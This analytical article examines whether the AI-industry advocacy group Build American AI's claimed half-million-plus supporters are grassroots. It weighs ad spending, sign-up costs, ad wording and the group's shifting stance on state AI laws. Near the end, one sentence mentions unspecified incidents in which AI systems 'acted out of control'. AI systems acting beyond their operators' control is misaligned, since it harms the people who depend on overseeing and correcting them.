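# Build American AI's paid sign-ups and its count of "grassroots" supporters

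## The group, its claim and the questions the claim raises

Build American AI is a US advocacy group that campaigns for a single federal law on artificial intelligence in place of separate state laws. It is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political network funded by investors and executives in the AI industry. In February 2026 the group announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 supporters nationwide, whom it called "grassroots advocates". A few weeks later, *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, traced the list mainly to online advertising that cost $500,000 to $600,000.

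Both statements can be true. The dispute is about the word "grassroots", which in politics means activity that ordinary people take up from their own conviction. Its opposite is astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, in which an interested party organises or pays for a campaign and presents it as if the public had started it on their own. Whether either word fits the list depends on who built it, what they wanted from it and exactly what they claimed.

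### Leading the Future and its network

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) put its initial funding at $100 million, named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as backers, and described a plan to support friendly candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections. The organisation said in its launch announcement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that it meant to be the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry".

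The organisation is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates. Its two leaders come from opposite parties. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Zac Moffatt co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, while Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network.

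The committees beneath them are also split by party. Think Big spends in contests involving Democrats and American Mission in contests involving Republicans, so the same donors can back sympathetic candidates in both parties. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online guide to the network's money, lists one later addition, a super PAC called Building the Future that supports candidates who favour data centres. It began running ads only in mid-October 2026.

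Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the US tax code. It may lobby and campaign within limits and need not publish its donors' names. When the group launched on 29 October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described it as an offshoot of a super PAC. The article reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on issue advertising by the following spring and leave candidates to the super PAC.

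The difference in disclosure affects how the public learns about each group's money. Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios could take those sums from Federal Election Commission filings for *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Build American AI had about $50 million in hand that August. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) notes that the public learned of this because the group told a journalist.

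Nathan Leamer is the nonprofit's executive director. He was previously vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, Moffatt's old firm, and Moore adds that Leamer advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Company filings that Transformer consulted list the group's legal president as Jill Barclay, a former managing director at Targeted Victory.

The nonprofit has its own officers but is only thinly separated from the super PAC. Moffatt and Vlasto, rather than Leamer, explained the new group's aims to Axios at its launch and later gave out its supporter numbers. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes the nonprofit as jointly run by one Republican operative and one from Democratic circles, which fits Moffatt and Vlasto better than Leamer and Barclay. For most purposes, Build American AI's claims about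 its popularity are therefore claims by the network.

Build American AI's main opponent is Public First Action, which argues for AI safety and transparency rules. It is also a 501(c)(4) that does not have to report its donors, and it has ties to three super PACs of its own. Its only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic.

### The campaign for one federal standard

The network chiefly wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides them. California has passed several such state laws, and other states have passed or are weighing their own. AI companies object that they would have to follow many different sets of rules and that some states would go too far. Preemption would give them one national rule to follow. How much the public would gain or lose depends on what that rule contained, since a weak one would mostly remove the state laws without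 replacing them. According to Transformer, Build American AI and its affiliates have never set out in detail what their national rule should contain.

Ecarma recounts that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. By November the White House and Republicans in Congress were trying again to preempt state AI laws, this time through a spending bill that Congress would have to pass.

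Leading the Future joined that effort on 24 November 2025 with a $10 million campaign. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, a reprint of a CNBC story, lists television, digital and social media ads and a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. Leamer justified the campaign by citing "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, and said the group had built a platform for Americans excited about AI to contact their members of Congress. He made the claim of public demand three months before the group announced any count of supporters that might back it up.

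Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom Leading the Future had chosen as its first electoral target, replied that he too wanted a federal standard, but that the question in dispute was whether to stop the states before Congress had produced one. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the following June he narrowly lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat.

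The two camps are closer than that exchange might suggest. CNBC reported, in a story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that both networks accept some guardrails and agree on some matters, such as protecting children online. It described preemption as their largest disagreement, though Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposed state laws as such, citing its support for New York's AI law. "For or against AI regulation" is therefore too coarse a description of what people on the supporter list were recruited to support.

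President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a federal framework overriding state protections. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for the framework and left it to Congress to write the law. From then on the network had to persuade members of the House and Senate. They answer to voters in their own districts and states, so a long list of constituents is useful in a way that a large advertising budget is not.

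### The supporter count from February to September 2026

Build American AI gave its first public figure on 24 February 2026, when it told the news outlet Axios that it had more than 500,000 supporters and aimed for one million "activists" by Memorial Day, 25 May. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, the group said it had found its supporters through "online petitions and digital outreach", and that they called congressional offices, signed petitions and sent letters to Congress but were not giving money. The group called people on the list "advocates" and "activists", which implies more involvement than signing up.

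Axios also explained that in policy fights dominated by large donors and companies, advocacy organisations often cite the size of their email lists as proof that ordinary people agree with them. Leading the Future had by then raised more than $125 million, and its critics could most easily argue that a handful of rich people were behind it.

The number then rose quickly. In March, Transformer reported that Leading the Future's leaders had told Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that the list was close to one million. If "close to" means at least 900,000, the list gained roughly 400,000 names in five weeks at most, or more than 11,000 a day. Between its launch in October and the February announcement, the group had averaged a little over 4,000 a day. The comparison is rough, since the February figure of "more than 500,000" may have been cautious or slightly old. Still, a group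 that recruits through advertising can speed up by buying more ads, so the jump need not mean that public enthusiasm had changed.

Both figures come from the network itself. Neither outlet reported having seen the list, and it is unclear whether the group removed duplicate names or people who later unsubscribed. Representatives of Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

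Fewer figures are available after March. In an article of 6 April, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the group would deploy a "digital army of activists" to call and email lawmakers, but did not say how large it would be. There appears to have been no public announcement after Memorial Day that the group had met its target. On 31 August the group launched a new campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to defend data centres, and its planned expenses included "grassroots engagement". Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) gave the group's cash balance but no supporter count. In September Ecarma found that many of the group's ads had urged people to sign a letter to Congress calling for a national AI plan.

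The group's silence about its count since March is hard to interpret. If it had nearly one million supporters then, it may have reached a million and moved on to data centres, which had become the more pressing fight. It may also have stalled, or decided that announcing a round number would invite another story about how it had found the names. The March figure is the last with a traceable origin, and it should be treated as a claim of nearly one million, not as evidence that the group reached a million.

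### Five questions about a list of supporters

People who call a list like this fake and people who insist it is real are often answering different questions. Such a list raises at least five questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

The claim raises the question of who paid to recruit the supporters. Charities, trade unions and political parties all buy advertising to find members, and few people think worse of the members for it. But paid recruitment changes what the total means. If half a million people had sought out Build American AI unprompted, their number would be fair evidence of demand for its policies. If they responded to ads, the number shows that some of the people who saw an ad were willing to respond, and how many people saw one depended heavily on the budget.

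One question is whether the people are real. A sponsor can invent names, or attach real people's names to messages they never approved. Transformer did not accuse Build American AI of either, and thought the list probably contained plenty of real people. That counts somewhat in the group's favour, but a real name shows only that somebody filled in a form.

Did the people who signed up understand what they were joining, and agree with it? This is hard to establish because "a national standard" for AI can mean strict federal rules to one reader and an end to state rules to another. Both could sign the same petition in good faith, but only the second would be pleased to learn that a lobbyist had cited the signature in support of preemption.

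Build American AI says its supporters take action after signing up. Brad Carson, the former congressman who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces and never delivers. Carson is a direct competitor, and his remark is an opinion. But Build American AI's own description also leaves room for doubt. It said that it built the list partly through online petitions, and it also gave signing petitions as one of the things its supporters do, so some of them may have done nothing beyond signing up.

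One question is whether the sponsor is disclosed, and it applies to both the group's name and its funders. Build American AI could put its name on every ad, and the public still could not look up a full list of the people and companies that finance it, because a 501(c)(4) need not publish one.

The answers can combine in almost any way. A company might openly pay to recruit real people who understand its position and then phone their senators, and hardly anyone would call that astroturfing. A volunteer with no sponsor might forge a thousand signatures. Saying that the supporters are real is therefore a poor reply to a complaint about who paid, as is saying that the list was bought when the question is whether the people on it are sincere.

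Under the definition given earlier, astroturfing is mainly a matter of presentation, and by that standard the February announcement is a borderline case. "Digital outreach" is a fair description of online advertising, so the group did not misstate its method. But it left out the money and used the word "grassroots", which suggests that no money was involved. For a congressional office deciding how much weight to give a call or letter, the wording of a press statement probably matters less than whether the constituent knows what the bill would do.

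## What the advertising records show

Transformer based its account of where Build American AI found its supporters on public advertising data from Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It reported that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on sign-up ads, which are online ads designed to collect viewers' contact details. The ads had received between 10 and 12 million views by the beginning of March 2026.

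Transformer wrote that advertising "appears to be the primary way" the group built its list. Transformer was right to be cautious, because journalists could see the ads and roughly what they cost but not how many people signed up through them. "Primary" also does not rule out other sources of names. The group did not answer Transformer's questions, but the methods it had described to Axios are consistent with the finding.

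Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* identifies the site as a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of AI safety work, and safety advocates are among Leading the Future's main opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticised Tarbell over its donors, who include the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Tarbell's director told the newspaper that the centre keeps strict editorial independence, and Transformer states that its funders neither choose nor review its stories.

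These ties are a reason to read the article's framing with some care. They matter less for its numbers, because anyone can look up the same ads. Repeating the count exactly would still be difficult, because Transformer gave only totals, without listing the ads it counted or saying how much of the money went to each company.

### Which ads the libraries include

Google and Meta each keep an ad library, a public database of political ads that gives ranges for each ad's cost and number of views. The companies define political ads differently, which affects how complete Transformer's totals are likely to be.

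According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the public can search all ads currently running on the company's platforms. For ads about social issues, elections or politics, Meta also publishes the spending, reach and funder's name, and keeps these records for seven years. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers in this category to go through an authorisation process. The category is broad, so an ad can fall into it because of its subject even if it names no politician.

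Google's *Political content* policy defines a US election ad as one that features a current officeholder or candidate at federal, state or territory level, a political party, or a ballot measure that has qualified for a state or territory ballot. Google's political dataset covers ads that meet this definition, including those on YouTube, and keeps them for seven years, according to *How to get started with the Political Ads Transparency Report dataset* by Google employees Ayodele and Weiss (2023).

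A campaign for a federal AI law could easily include some ads that Google classes as political and others that it doesn't. One of Build American AI's ads invoked President Trump, an officeholder, and would qualify as political. Another included the phrase "Congress must act now", which on its own names no officeholder, party or ballot measure. If that ad ran on Google and named nobody else, Google had no reason to publish its cost. PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to transparency center* describes separate tabs for political ads and for ads on all topics, but mentions spending ranges only for the political tab.

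Google's British policy also covers only ads that feature politicians, parties or referendums, and spending figures from Britain give some idea of how much such a definition can leave out. *Google's “election ads” Policy and Ad Library are a failure of transparency*, by the campaign group Who Targets Me, found more than £143 million of British advertising in Meta's library and £2.0 million in Google's. Part of that gap may reflect advertisers' preference for Meta, and American campaigns buy many more ads that name candidates, so the ratio does not carry over to the United States. But it suggests that Transformer's total is more likely to be missing Google ads than Meta ads.

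### What the figures measure

Both companies publish ranges for individual ads. PPC Land cites a Google ad listed as costing between $200 and $300, with its views also given as a range. To total a campaign, a researcher has to add up the lower and upper bounds separately, or assume that each ad fell somewhere in the middle. If Transformer added the bounds, the true totals are probably near the centre of its ranges, at about 11 million views and $550,000. The total would be as low as $500,000 only if every ad had cost the minimum for its range.

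Meta's share of the total could be calculated more exactly. Kulkarni (2018) said in *Introducing the Ad Archive Report* that Meta's new summary report for US political ads included searchable tables of exact spending. Meta still offers a downloadable report for a chosen country and period. But this report includes everything an advertiser spent on political ads, so a researcher would still have to separate the ads that collected sign-ups from those that only promoted a message.

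A view is one showing of an ad on a screen, which both companies call an impression, so one person can account for many views. Ayodele and Weiss describe Google's data as showing how many users saw an ad, but the sample search in their post counts impressions. If the average viewer saw Build American AI's ads three times, 11 million views would mean fewer than four million people.

Neither library shows how many people filled in a form. They also do not cover text messages, email lists rented from another organisation, or names bought from a petition website. Ads that a contractor or an ally runs under its own name would not turn up in a search for Build American AI.

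Ads on other platforms are even harder to track. IDJC's *Final 2024 Report* (2024), from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship, says that its researchers could not track ads on TikTok, Google, YouTube or Snapchat as they could on Meta. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, catalogues the AI industry's political ads, but its *AI Super PACs* (2026) acknowledges that the catalogue cannot include every digital ad. Paid posts by influencers are another gap. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) publicised a WIRED story reporting that Build American AI had promoted its message through undisclosed influencer ads on TikTok and Instagram. Meta lets the public search for influencer posts that carry a paid partnership label, but this search does not find unlabelled ones.

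### The cost of each sign-up

If all 500,000 supporters came from the ads that Transformer counted, each sign-up cost $1.00 to $1.20 and took 20 to 24 views, so between 4% and 5% of views produced a sign-up. Regardless of the size of the list, the group paid at least $42 per thousand views, if it spent $500,000 on 12 million views, and at most $60, if it spent $600,000 on 10 million.

The same sums for the later claim of nearly one million supporters give results twice as impressive:

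| If every supporter came from the counted ads | 500,000 supporters | 1,000,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per sign-up | $1.00–$1.20 | $0.50–$0.60 |
| Views per sign-up | 20–24 | 10–12 |
| Share of views that produced a sign-up | 4.2–5.0% | 8.3–10.0% |
| Cost per thousand views | $42–$60 | $42–$60 |

The dates of the supporter counts and the ad totals do not match exactly. Build American AI announced 500,000 supporters on 24 February, a few days before Transformer's ad totals end, so some of the views probably came too late to contribute to that number. The ads would then have needed to produce slightly more sign-ups per view than the table shows. For the million-supporter column, the calculation may instead leave out some ads, because Leading the Future's leaders gave that figure around the time the totals end or later, and any ads that ran in between are not counted. If Build American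 AI kept paying $1.00 to $1.20 per name, another 400,000 to 500,000 names would have cost it $400,000 to $600,000 more.

The implied sign-up rate is even higher per person than per view. If the average viewer saw the ads three times, 10 to 12 million views would represent 3.3 to 4 million people. To produce 500,000 supporters, 12.5% to 15% of them would have had to give their contact details.

### What other nonprofits pay

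M+R, a consultancy that works for nonprofits, publishes an annual study of their online campaigns. The 2026 edition, which uses 2025 data from 180 organisations, includes the advertising cost of acquiring a "lead", a new contact who might later act or donate. The median cost was $2.81 across all digital advertising, $3.64 on Meta, and $1.59 in a category of other channels that includes vendors such as Care2 and Civic Shout, which charge a fixed price per name.

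The table below applies those prices to Build American AI's recorded spending.

| M+R category | Average cost per new contact | Contacts that $500,000–$600,000 would buy | Cost of 500,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other channels, including fixed-price vendors | $1.59 | 314,000–377,000 | $0.8 million |
| All digital advertising | $2.81 | 178,000–214,000 | $1.4 million |
| Meta | $3.64 | 137,000–165,000 | $1.8 million |

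At ordinary prices, the recorded ads would have produced between a quarter and three-quarters of the list, depending on the channel. The low end is more relevant, because Transformer's data came from Meta and Google and would not include purchases from a petition vendor. The average prices vary between editions of M+R's report, although the firm warns against comparing them because different organisations take part each year. M+R's *Advertising* (2025) put the overall cost at $2.09 per contact for 2024, and even at that price the recorded spending would have bought fewer than 300,000 contacts.

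The sign-up rate is further from normal than the cost. *Takeaways from M+R's Benchmarks Study 2026*, by the European campaign trainers ECDA, gives an average price of $16.38 per thousand views on social media. At that price, a nonprofit paying $3.64 per contact on Meta gets about 4.5 contacts from every thousand views. Build American AI would have needed about 45. That means it paid roughly three times the usual price for its views and got ten times the usual number of sign-ups from them.

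That comparison depends heavily on the $16.38, and ECDA may have miscopied a nearby figure, because its price for a thousand views of display advertising, $3.64, is identical to M+R's cost per contact on Meta. But a separate source, Superads' *Facebook Ads CPM Benchmarks for Nonprofit*, supports the general level. It draws on ads from all countries and shows nonprofits paying about $10.62 per thousand views in July 2025 and $13.68 at the end of a 13-month period. By either source's figures, $42 to $60 is expensive.

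Whatagraph's *100+ PPC Benchmarks 2026* (2026) gives a median of $1.92 per click for Facebook campaigns that collect contact details. Build American AI would have paid less for a completed form than these advertisers typically pay for a click, even though some of the people who click never finish the form. *B2B advertising benchmarks* reports that 153 companies that sell to other businesses got clicks from only 0.67% of the views of their LinkedIn ads.

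The ads can be compared with emails to people who already care about a cause. When the nonprofits that M+R studied emailed their subscribers a simple request, such as signing a petition, 2.3% clicked and 1.4% completed the action. This means roughly six in ten of those who clicked finished the form, although M+R calculates each median separately, so the figure isn't exact. If viewers of Build American AI's ads finished the form at the same rate, 7% to 8% of views would have had to lead to a click. It would be odd for strangers scrolling through Facebook to click about three times as often as a charity's own subscribers, even allowing for the many subscribers who never open the email.

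### Possible explanations for the gap

Many supporters may have come from sources other than the recorded sign-up ads. If those ads performed like an average nonprofit's ads on Meta, they brought in about 150,000 people, leaving 350,000 unexplained. In February Axios reported that Build American AI was running a "multi million dollar advertising push" on cable, broadcast and digital platforms. The sign-up ads that Transformer counted cost only 5% or 6% of the $10 million the group had planned to spend on issue advertising by the spring. A television viewer who looked up the group and joined would add to the supporter count but not to the recorded cost of sign-up ads.

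The group could also have afforded to buy the missing names. At the $1.59 average for M+R's category of other channels, 350,000 contacts would cost about $560,000, close to what the group spent on the recorded ads. It is unknown whether the group bought any, but if it did, Transformer's total would be too low, and paid recruitment would account for even more of the list than the article suggested. Only a large number of unpaid sign-ups, for example through friends or news coverage, would strengthen the group's claim to be a grassroots movement.

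Alternatively, the ads may have been unusually good at collecting names. A skilled advertiser can pay less per contact than the average. Rally's *2025 UK & Ireland Digital Benchmarks Study is live* (2025) gives a median of £2.86 per contact on Meta for British and Irish charities, and the agency says it is always amazed at how high this is compared with some of its clients' results. Rally sells advertising services and has an interest in saying so, but M+R also found wide variation between platforms and within some of them.

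Build American AI also had less reason than a charity to be selective. Many charities recruit contacts in the hope that they will donate, and M+R points out that a supporter who costs more to recruit may be a more valuable donor. Build American AI was not collecting donations, so it could take the cheapest names available and make the form as quick as possible. Platforms can also charge more to show an ad to the people most likely to respond, which would fit the group's expensive views and frequent sign-ups. These factors could plausibly explain a cost of $1.10 per name, though a tenfold difference in the sign-up rate is a lot to attribute to skill. If so, the names were cheap partly because joining took little commitment.

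Double counting could explain the low cost only if the duplicates were free. If one person answered two ads and the group counted two supporters, it still paid for both sign-ups. Suppose the ads recruited 200,000 people and the group counted every later petition signature as a new supporter. At M+R's average response rate, one email to all of them would add about 2,800 signatures, and reaching 500,000 would take more than 100 emails in the four months between the group's launch and its announcement. Duplicates could be more common if the group merged lists from several sources without checking for overlap.

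The remaining explanation is that the group bought sign-up ads that Transformer could not see, such as issue ads on Google. At the average Meta price, 500,000 names would have cost $1.2 million to $1.3 million on top of the recorded spending. That sum is large compared with Transformer's total but modest for an organisation with a $10 million advertising plan.

Missing views alone would not explain the gap. At $16.38 per thousand views, the recorded spending would have bought 31 to 37 million views, and the sign-up rate would fall to about 1.5%. The cost per sign-up would still be $1.00 to $1.20, about a third of the Meta average, so it is a safer measure of how unusual the campaign was than the sign-up rate. A good advertiser with some help from other channels could achieve that cost. A list of one million at half that cost per sign-up is much harder to believe without further spending.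 The group probably did spend more, since Ecarma found it still running ads for a letter to Congress in September.

### Records that could settle the question

The group's claimed total rose by roughly 400,000 between 24 February and late March. If sign-up ads were still the main source of names, spending on them should have nearly doubled over the same weeks. If spending stayed low, most of the new names came from elsewhere. A researcher could still check this in the ad libraries because both companies keep political ads for seven years, at least for ads that meet Google's definition.

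The remaining records are private. Build American AI's advertising accounts would show its exact spending and could show how many people clicked each ad and completed the form. Invoices from petition sites, texting companies and list brokers would show any names it bought. The supporter list would show how many different people are on it and, if the group recorded where each entry came from, how many arrived through an ad. The group could publish those totals by source without identifying any supporters, and an outside auditor could check them against the list.

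## What people signed and what they were asked to do

An audit could establish how many people are on Build American AI's list, but not what they wanted from Congress. The best evidence of that is the text they saw when they signed up and what they did afterwards.

### The wording of the ads and the letter

According to Transformer, the group's ads invited people to give their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." Other ads were about legislation. Some of these sounded like calls for more regulation, and others opposed state rules. The table lists wordings that Transformer and Ecarma quoted, and how each might look to someone who wants stricter AI rules.

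| Wording | Where it appeared | Could someone who wants stricter rules agree? |
|---|---|---|
| "beat China" | Sign-up ads, by March 2026 | Yes, since it has nothing to do with regulation |
| "Congress must act now" | Ad, by March 2026 | Yes, and many such people say the same |
| "support President Trump's call for a national standard" | Ad, by March 2026 | Yes, if they do not know what Trump proposed |
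| "state-by-state AI rules" (as something to oppose) | Several ads, by March 2026 | Only if they expect federal rules to be as strict |
| "let's clear away unnecessary regulations" | Letter template on the group's website | Probably not |
| "a unified approach to how this technology is adopted" | Letter to Congress, advertised by September 2026 | Yes |
| "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt" | Ad, August 2026 | Only if they expect federal rules to be as strict |

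A person who wanted stricter rules could therefore have joined in good faith. "National standard" is especially easy to misread, because in everyday use a standard is a minimum that a product has to meet, as with car safety or drinking water. Trump used the term differently in a November 2025 post, quoted by Newsio, that called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A Facebook user who hadn't followed the debate might not have recognised the reference.

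The group's website would have done little to correct the mistake. Apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation there, in the template for a letter to legislators. A visitor who filled in a form and left would not have learned whether the group wanted more regulation or less. The template is only slightly clearer. It opposes unnecessary regulations, which nobody favours, but doesn't say which ones are necessary, so a lawmaker who received the letter would reasonably take it as a request for fewer rules.

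Leamer set out the group's position more fully in two coalition letters to Congress that he signed. The first, in January 2026, was organised by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for "regulatory clarity and consistency" and a lasting national approach. The second, published by Independent Women (2026) in March, urged Congress to adopt Trump's framework and warned of "a patchwork of restrictive and inconsistent policies". It also accepted that states should keep enforcing their laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. People who answered an ad about China or jobs saw none of this detail.

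Opponents of preemption have written petitions that are harder to misread. *Block Trump’s AI safety ban*, from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asks Congress to oppose any bill that includes "federal preemption of state AI laws" and tells signers that more regulation is needed. The title is loaded, since preemption would ban state laws and not safety itself, but a person who signs the petition knows the signature will count against preemption.

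Nobody can say how many of Build American AI's supporters misunderstood what they were joining. Transformer gave one combined view count for all the sign-up ads, which doesn't show what share of people came through the ambiguous ones. Those who answered an ad against "state-by-state AI rules" had a fair idea of the group's aims. Many others may have had no opinion on preemption and simply liked the idea of American companies staying ahead of Chinese ones.

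The group also tailored its appeals to different audiences. Ecarma found some ads with flags that said America must lead the AI race, and others that criticised Wall Street elitism and promoted AI as a route to "a more inclusive economy". Political campaigns routinely do this, and people can support the same policy for different reasons. But the letter advertised in September called for investment in the electricity grid and chipmaking, which someone could want while opposing preemption. If the group combines everyone who answers any of these appeals into one total, that total cannot show how many people support any one of them.

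### From giving an address to calling an office

The group calls its supporters "activists", a word that could cover very different amounts of effort. Giving an email address takes a few seconds and commits a person to nothing. Signing a petition means agreeing with a text, although many websites collect the signature and the email address in the same click. To send a letter written by the organisation, a constituent has to identify their representative and put their name to a specific request. A phone call is harder because the caller has to speak to a member of staff and may have to explain what they want. Going to a meeting can take half a day, and few people who had forgotten joining the cause would go.

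Build American AI told Axios that its supporters call, write and sign petitions. It did not mention meetings or say how many people had taken each action. Its description would be accurate even if 499,000 people had signed a petition and 1,000 had called.

Most people on any large email list do very little. At the 1.4% response rate in M+R's study, one message to 500,000 supporters would produce about 7,000 signatures or letters, and presumably fewer calls. A list that size could still be useful. Spread evenly, it would include about 1,150 people in each House district. If one in ten of them called their representative's office in the same week, the office would notice.

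The network has given a number for only one of these activities, the 10,000 calls it planned for the first week of its November 2025 campaign. Divided equally among the 535 members of the House and Senate, that would be about 19 calls each, in a week shortened by Thanksgiving. Concentrating the calls on a few dozen undecided members could have made a much stronger impression.

It is unclear who was supposed to make the calls. Build American AI had been public for less than four weeks. To get 10,000 responses at M+R's response rate, it would have had to email about 700,000 people, more than the number of supporters it reported three months later. Its first supporters may have been unusually keen, or the group may have contacted each of them many times. The campaign could also have hired a firm to phone people and connect them to their representatives, in which case the callers would not have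 had to be on the group's list.

CNBC reported the target of 10,000 calls on the day the campaign began, before anyone could know how many would be made. Neither Axios in February nor Transformer in March gave a count of calls or letters, or quoted a congressional office that had received any. Those offices would be the best source, since they commonly log what constituents contact them about. A reporter could ask several of them whether messages on AI rose the week the campaign began. Without such a check, the only evidence that supporters take action is the group's own statement.

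### The endorsements of state laws

By June 2026 the network had changed its public position on state legislation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI had endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and that Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Both laws concern the safety of the most advanced AI models, and the network had spent the previous autumn trying to override state laws of this kind.

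SB 315 requires developers to publish a framework for managing risk, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with state regulators, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor each year, which no other US law had required.

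Several technology trade groups opposed the bill, including NetChoice, which had signed the March letter to Congress alongside Leamer. They argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak because the audit duties do not begin until 2028. Build American AI's endorsement put it at odds with at least one ally. But the group endorsed the bill after it had passed, and shortly after OpenAI had endorsed it, so the group took little risk and its supporters had no chance to influence the vote.

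Moffatt and Vlasto's support for the RAISE Act looks like a sharper reversal, but the law they endorsed was weaker than the bill they had attacked. In Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to soften the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties before she signed the bill. Leading the Future backed that version while spending about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

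That accounts for part of the change. Critics are entitled to say that a bill is no longer too strict for them. But Moffatt and Vlasto had also objected to a "patchwork", and that objection applies to mild state laws as much as to harsh ones.

Someone could consistently support these state laws for now and still want Congress to replace them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, uses the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which states pass similar laws and Congress later builds a national one on them. Latham & Watkins found that SB 315 largely follows the laws in California and New York. If other states copied those laws too, companies would get much of the uniformity they want without preemption, although the copies can differ, as the Illinois audits show.

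The network kept seeking a replacement for state rules. Build American AI ran its ad about rules that vary from state to state in August, two months after the endorsements. In September, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz as still spending heavily on a national framework that would override state rules. The endorsements are better understood as acceptance of particular state laws than as support for state regulation in general.

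Public opinion may also have pressured the network. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, argue that voters' desire for regulation had made it untenable to support preemption without an equivalent federal standard. They wrote this in October, after several incidents in which AI systems acted out of control, so their argument explains the network's later difficulties better than its decision in the spring. Still, a group that expected this shift among voters would have had good reason to find a few state laws it could support.

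### Whom the list speaks for

These changes affect what the supporter count means. By June, a person who had joined in February to stop "state-by-state AI rules" was on the list of a group that endorsed such a rule. For someone who had joined by mistake, hoping for stricter regulation, the group's position was now somewhat closer to their own. The group could cite both as supporters of its old position and then of its new one, though neither had done anything further.

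Supporters seem to have had no formal part in the decision. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone decide on candidates, policy and operations. Hunt was denying that OpenAI directs the network, but his answer also excludes supporters. Leamer had described it differently, saying that the corporate funders "all have a say", but he did not mention supporters either. The group may have surveyed its list privately, but if it had asked half a million people about SB 315 and most had approved, it would have had good reason to publish the result.

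Many respectable advocacy groups also set policy without asking their mailing lists. People who join them can usually guess what the group will do from its long record or detailed programme, and they can leave if it disappoints them. Build American AI was a few months old and had never described its preferred national standard in detail. Its supporters can unsubscribe, but that is a useful check on the group only if they learn that its policy has changed.

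A signature is evidence of what someone thought about a particular text on the day they signed it. The group could fairly tell a senator how many people had sent a letter against unnecessary regulations. It would be less fair to cite the whole list as support for SB 315, or for a preemption bill drafted a year after most of those listed had signed up.

The same difficulty arises with the group's campaign for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Axios did not specify whether the "grassroots engagement" planned for it involves the existing list. If supporters are distributed like the population, about 6% of them, or 30,000 people on a list of 500,000, live in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, where the campaign began. They could fill many public meetings if they agreed with the group.

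Someone who wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones may still object to a data centre near their home, especially if it might raise their electricity bill. Build American AI has tried to address that concern by praising the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who has required companies to pay their own infrastructure costs and paused new grid approvals pending an audit. It also named Colorado and Georgia as models, and said it would expand the campaign as state legislatures draft bills for 2027. These positions are compatible with wanting a federal AI law, but Build American AI is asking supporters to take sides in local disputes over land, power and taxes that its earlier ads did not mention.

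### Carson's criticism and the group's defence

Brad Carson of the rival group Public First Action called the list "vaporware", a term for advertised software that does not exist. The supporters apparently do exist, so the word fits better as a criticism of Build American AI for advertising them as "activists" without showing how active they are.

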